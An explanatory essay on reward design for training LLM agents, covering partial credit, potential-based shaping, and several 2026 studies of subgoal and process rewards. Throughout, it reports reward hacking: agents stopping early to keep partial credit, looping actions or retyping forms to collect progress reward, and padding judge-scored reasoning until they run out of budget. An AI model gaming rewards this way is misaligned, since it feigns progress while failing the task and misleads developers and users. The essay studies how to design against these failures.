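Suppose a robot holding a clean egg is standing in front of a closed microwave. To open the door, it has to hold the egg in one hand, and half the time it drops the egg. A scoring rule gives 0.75 for a clean egg in the hand, 1 for an egg in the microwave and 0 for an egg on the floor. If the robot stops now, it is sure of 0.75. If it goes on, it averages 0.5. A robot trained to raise this score would learn to stand there holding the egg and never finish the task.

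If an agent loses all its credit when it fails, taking a guaranteed partial score of *c* earns more on average than trying to finish with a chance of success below *c*. Generous partial credit therefore makes stopping early more attractive.

*AgentBoard*'s running maximum removes this incentive in the kitchen. The robot keeps its 0.75 even if it drops the egg, so continuing scores 0.875 on average. But the problem returns when an agent has to choose between routes. Suppose the subgoal list assumes a stove. The agent always reaches 0.75 with the stove but can never finish the task that way, whereas the blast furnace lets it finish half the time and scores zero otherwise. The stove averages 0.75 and the furnace 0.5, so the score favours the route that never succeeds. A developer who uses this score to choose between two already trained agents can likewise pick the one that completes the task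 less often.

One remedy is to reward completion separately. If the reward is 1 for completing the task plus a quarter of the progress score, and a completed task counts as full progress, the stove route gets 0.19 and the furnace route averages 0.63.

### Paying for changes in progress

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. An agent that nearly always fails learns little from a reward for success alone, so researchers often add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

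Rewarding progress is easy to do badly. If an agent gets 0.25 every time it opens the fridge, it can raise its score by opening and closing the door repeatedly. Ten openings add 2.5, more than the whole task is worth. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to avoid this, which is to give every state a number, called its potential, and reward the agent for the change in potential. Here the potential is 0.25 with the fridge open and 0 with it closed, so closing the door loses the 0.25 gained by opening it.

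| Action | Paid for each opening | Paid for the change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the fridge | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Closes it | 0 | −0.25 |
| Opens it again | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Closes it again | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0 |

The full formula for the extra reward at each step is

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is the potential, *s* is the state before the action and *s′* the state after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the amount by which training shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The table uses γ = 1. Over an attempt of *T* steps, everything in the middle cancels, and the extra rewards add up to

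γ*ᵀ*Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential at the end always counts as zero, the total of the extra rewards depends only on where the agent started. Every attempt from the same starting point therefore gets the same extra total, so the best behaviour under the shaped reward is also the best under the original one.

That guarantee has conditions:

- **The potential depends only on the state.** The state can include a record of what the agent has done, but the agent can't get a different potential for the same state.
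- **The formula uses the same γ as the training.** Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer pays the plain difference, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Opening the fridge earns 0.25, and closing it one step later costs 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Each loop now makes a small profit.
- **The potential is zero when the episode ends**, including when the agent gives up or runs out of steps.

The last condition, a final potential of zero, removes the incentive for the robot in the egg example to stop early. A robot that stops at a potential of 0.75 has gained 0.75 along the way but loses it all at the end, for a total of 0, while continuing still earns 0.5 on average. Without the final zero, the robot keeps its 0.75, and stopping can again be the better choice.

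This doesn't make the potential a good score for comparing agents, because the theorem holds for any potential. A designer could use the number of open cupboards as the potential, and the best behaviour would still be to put a clean egg in the microwave, even though that number would be a poor way to rank agents.

A learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that shaping is equivalent to using the original reward and starting those estimates at the potential instead of at zero. The potential is therefore a first guess, and the agent corrects a bad one with enough learning. A leaderboard has no such correction, because it uses the potential itself as the score.

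The theorem also covers only optimal behaviour, and real training stops long before the agent reaches it. A potential based on the stove doesn't ultimately make the furnace a worse choice, but it may lead the agent to practise with the stove until training ends.

### Rewards that rose while results fell

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films, covering four jobs: choosing shots, ordering them, making a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions. The agent received 50 training updates.

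One version learned only from an outcome reward for the finished work. A second also received a process reward, based on scores that a judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave every turn. A third started with both rewards, but the weight of the process reward fell to zero between updates 20 and 30. The researchers used a different model to judge outcomes that needed a judge, so the results can't be explained by a quirk of one judge affecting both rewards.

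| Training | Average task score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which the judge scored highly. It then often ran out of budget before submitting anything. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the process reward seems to have been useful early in training and to have stopped being useful as the agent optimised for it.

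The judge scored the quality of individual turns, not the share of subgoals met, so the result applies to subgoal scores only by analogy. The fixed process reward also did better than the outcome reward alone on the sound-and-transitions job, which takes the most turns, scoring 0.239 against 0.201. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero during training raised the score to 0.293. On the three shorter jobs, the reduced-weight and outcome-only versions scored almost the same, averaging 0.568 and 0.559.

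Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight version went wrong. Someone training a different agent wouldn't know the right moment in advance and would have to watch the outcome reward for early signs that training is going wrong. Reducing the weight also didn't fully solve the problem, and the agent was still cut off about twenty times as often as the outcome-only agent.

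Rewarding an agent for its level of progress, instead of for a change in it, can cause a similar failure. Suppose a web agent earns 0.75 on every turn for which a form is three quarters complete. Pressing "submit" would end the attempt and stop the rewards, so the agent would do better by retyping the same fields until time ran out. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for the level in a set of command-line tasks. More attempts ran out of room before the agent submitted anything than with rewards for the change. The average graded score on the test tasks was 0.29 either way, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

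Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, he advises looking first at each reward component separately and at the agent's behaviour. He also recommends making the reward depend on correctness. A strict version of that rule would give no reward for progress unless the final answer was right, which would remove the incentive to stop early, but also partial credit for failed attempts.

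### Subgoal rewards that helped

Wang and colleagues trained web agents with a method called MiRA, which pays for changes in estimated progress:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each task.
2. A model checks which subgoals an attempt had met at each step.
3. Software turns these checks into progress labels that rise evenly from one subgoal to the next. Only successful attempts provide labels.
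4. A second model, the potential critic, learns to predict the labels.
5. During training, the agent receives the ordinary reward for success plus 0.3 times the change in predicted progress.

The labels include a sensible precaution against stopping early. Suppose an attempt meets its three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6, but the agent needs until step 9 to check its work and exit. Ordinary counting would give it full progress at step 6. MiRA stretches the last third over steps 4 to 9, so progress at step 7 is 0.87 and the agent still has something to gain by finishing. (Between subgoals the labels measure elapsed time, as the frame-position labels for robots do.)

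On WebArena-Lite, an agent built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 completed 43.0% of tasks after this training. The same model completed 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier method without subgoal rewards, and about 35% with MiRA without the potential critic. This is good evidence that subgoal rewards can raise the number of finished tasks, not only the subgoal score.

The theorem doesn't explain the success, because MiRA doesn't meet its conditions. The potential critic keeps changing during training, and the extra reward leaves out γ. Wang and colleagues say they follow a practical version of shaping rather than the classical one. It probably helps that the reward for success is larger than the total an agent can earn from progress.

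Training also changed how the agent fails. It got stuck partway in about 21% of attempts, down from about 33% for the same model trained only to imitate demonstrations. But it stopped in the wrong place or with the wrong answer in about 31%, an increase. Wang and colleagues see the same tendency in all the agents they trained, so the subgoals may not be the cause. They point instead to the reward for ending successfully, and to a judge that often accepted the right page without checking the answer. They consider the change an improvement, since the agent now gets to the end. Users may disagree, because a stuck agent is easier to notice than one that confidently returns a wrong answer.

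In their check of the subgoals, about 21% of attempts that met every subgoal on the list failed. The list also missed valid routes, since about 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal, though some of those may be the checker's mistakes. The share of subgoals met ranked attempts fairly well, placing a successful attempt above a failed one about 84% of the time (counting ties as half).

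These attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the score kept much of its meaning after optimisation, though it may have lost some. Wang and colleagues don't give the same figures for the agent before training, and they had revised the instructions for writing subgoals until the lists did well on this kind of check.

### Impossible tasks

A reward for progress can mislead an agent if the tasks are broken, even when the formula is fine. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 practice websites, such as shops and banks. At first, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. The others had broken links, missing buttons or contradictory data. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share to 94.8%.

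Their progress score is a weighted share of conditions that the software checks in the site's database and the user's session. The reward at each step is

1 if the task is now complete + α × (change in progress) − a penalty for an invalid update − a small cost per step

where α sets how much progress counts. An agent that undoes its work loses the credit, and the cost per step discourages it from wandering around.

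The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time and measured how often the trained agent succeeded on sites it had not seen.

| Version | Feasible tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| No check that updates to the database are valid | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| No progress reward | 94.8% | 42.6% |
| No check that tasks are feasible | 75.6% | 38.5% |

The progress reward added 16 points, but removing the feasibility check lowered performance more than removing the reward did. On an impossible task, partial credit is the only positive reward an agent can earn, so training on such tasks can only teach it to raise its progress score without completing the task.

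Zhang and colleagues intend every progress condition to be necessary for the task. If they are right, the conditions are landmarks, and the score is fair to every route. But one type of condition is visiting a required page, and many websites let people reach the same form from a menu, a search box or a link in a message. Visiting a page is a safe subgoal only if every route to completing the task goes through that page.

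### A progress function made for training

Hu and colleagues went further and designed their tasks around the progress score. Their collection, TEV-GYM, has 1,170 command-line tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's database from six months of messy sales files. For each task, a program creates the correct data, then corrupts a copy and gives that copy to the agent. The correct data stay hidden from the agent, and software can compare the agent's files with them at any point.

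The progress function Φ is a weighted sum over parts of the job. Each part gets no more credit than the weakest part it depends on, so correct sales totals calculated from a wrong table earn nothing. Hu and colleagues require three properties:

- **Anchored.** Φ is 0 for the untouched files and for 14 attempts to cheat, and it is 1 exactly when the final pass-or-fail check would accept the work.
- **Monotone.** Φ rises as the agent completes parts of the job and falls if the agent destroys them.
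- **Independent.** The code that calculates Φ is separate from the code of the final check, so a bug in one doesn't automatically affect the other.

An anchored score would have given the idle factory robots nothing.

The reward for a whole attempt is

*R* = (1 if the agent submits and passes) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

Every pass earns 1.25, and no failure earns more than 0.25. Hu and colleagues deliberately break the theorem's last condition by letting the agent keep its final potential.

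Their training method makes several attempts at each task and compares them. If every attempt fails and failure earns 0, their scores are identical and there is nothing to compare. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. Setting the final potential to zero would give all those failures the same total again. In one test of 192 attempts at versions of the shop task, half by an untrained model and half by a trained one, none passed, but Φ varied within every group of eight. In one group, an attempt reached Φ = 1 and still failed because the agent never submitted its finished work.

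The drawback is that the reward can favour an agent that succeeds less often. Suppose one agent never finishes but always reaches 0.75, and another succeeds in 10% of attempts and makes no progress in the rest. The first averages a reward of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 and the second 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.13. The second would need a success rate above 15% to score higher. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That limit is reassuring for agents that usually succeed, but their larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, fully solved only about 3% of these tasks before training.

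Giving progress a smaller weight wouldn't fix this when every attempt in a group fails, which is where it matters most. Progress is then the only difference between the attempts, and the method's scaling cancels the weight, so the agent trains on the progress score alone. Hu and colleagues argue that this is safe in their setting because Φ measures exact progress towards a known answer. I accept that for their files, but few real tasks come with a hidden answer key.

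The results are encouraging but limited. After training, the larger model's success rate rose from 9% to 14% and from 4% to 10% on two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks it had not trained on. The benchmark's own tests determined whether each task was completed. To find out how much the progress reward contributed, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without it and tested both versions on 18 other tasks. The average graded score was 0.29 with the reward and 0.25 without. But the version trained with the reward fully solved only two of the 18 tasks at least once in five tries, compared with one for the other version.

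### Crediting only an unbroken run

A simpler safeguard is to stop counting at the first subgoal an agent misses. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to train models on hard mathematics. A language model turns each problem into four subproblems, the last of which is the original problem. If the model being trained gets the first, second and fourth right, its marks of (1, 1, 0, 1) become (1, 1, 0, 0). The rule is meant to stop it from getting credit for later answers it didn't properly work out.

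| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original problems only | 40.3 |
| Parts shown, credit for the last part only | 43.9 |
| Credit for each part separately | 41.9 |
| Credit for an unbroken run of parts | 44.2 |

Without the rule, giving the model credit for the parts was worse than showing it the parts and rewarding only the last one. With the rule, giving credit for the parts was better by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. So the rule seems to prevent harm from partial credit, but most of the benefit came from showing the model the parts.

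The rule suits mathematics, where later parts usually build on earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that even there, an ambiguous part can block credit for everything after it. They limit this effect by using the original problem, with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, for half of the attempts.

A rule that credits only an unbroken run of subgoals can be very unfair to agents. If the first subgoal is to open the fridge and the agent takes an egg from the counter instead, it gets no credit for the rest of the task, however well it does. The rule would also cut the score of every successful MiRA attempt that skipped a subgoal. Back-filling the skipped subgoals would restore the credit, but it would also reward agents that skipped a step they needed.

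### Safeguards when there are several routes

The table compares four rewards for the agent that takes its egg from the fridge and the one that takes it from the counter. The comparison uses the list that requires the fridge. In the last two columns, both agents stop while holding a clean egg.

| Reward | Fridge, finished | Counter, finished | Fridge, stopped | Counter, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
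| Share of subgoals | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Unbroken run | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Success + 0.25 × share | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Success + change in potential, zero at the end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, an agent that takes the listed route and stops early scores at least as high as one that finishes by the other route. A separate reward for success fixes that, and the remaining bias toward the listed route is small among finished attempts. The bias matters more among attempts that stopped early, because on a hard task those may be the only ones the agent has to learn from.

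The last rule treats both routes alike but gives the stopped attempts the same total as an attempt that did nothing. It can still help a training method that rewards individual steps, since the rewards then show which actions raised the potential, but not one that compares only the totals of whole attempts.

TEV-GYM avoids much of this dilemma by judging what the agent has produced, not how. Two attempts that end with the same files get the same reward, whatever order or method the agent used. A similar function for the kitchen would check for a clean egg and ignore the fridge. A function of this kind would still miss work that doesn't change what it checks. An agent that does all its calculations in a scratch folder and copies the results over at the end would score 0 if it ran out of time just before copying.

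Reducing the weight of a process reward to zero, as Zhao and colleagues did, also ends the bias against other routes, because only the outcome then counts. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the same with subgoals. By that point, though, the agent may have practised the listed route so much that it rarely tries another. The method also needs an outcome reward that the agent can sometimes earn. The trailer editors could get a partial outcome score for a mediocre trailer, but an agent that has never put an egg in the microwave would have no reward to learn from.
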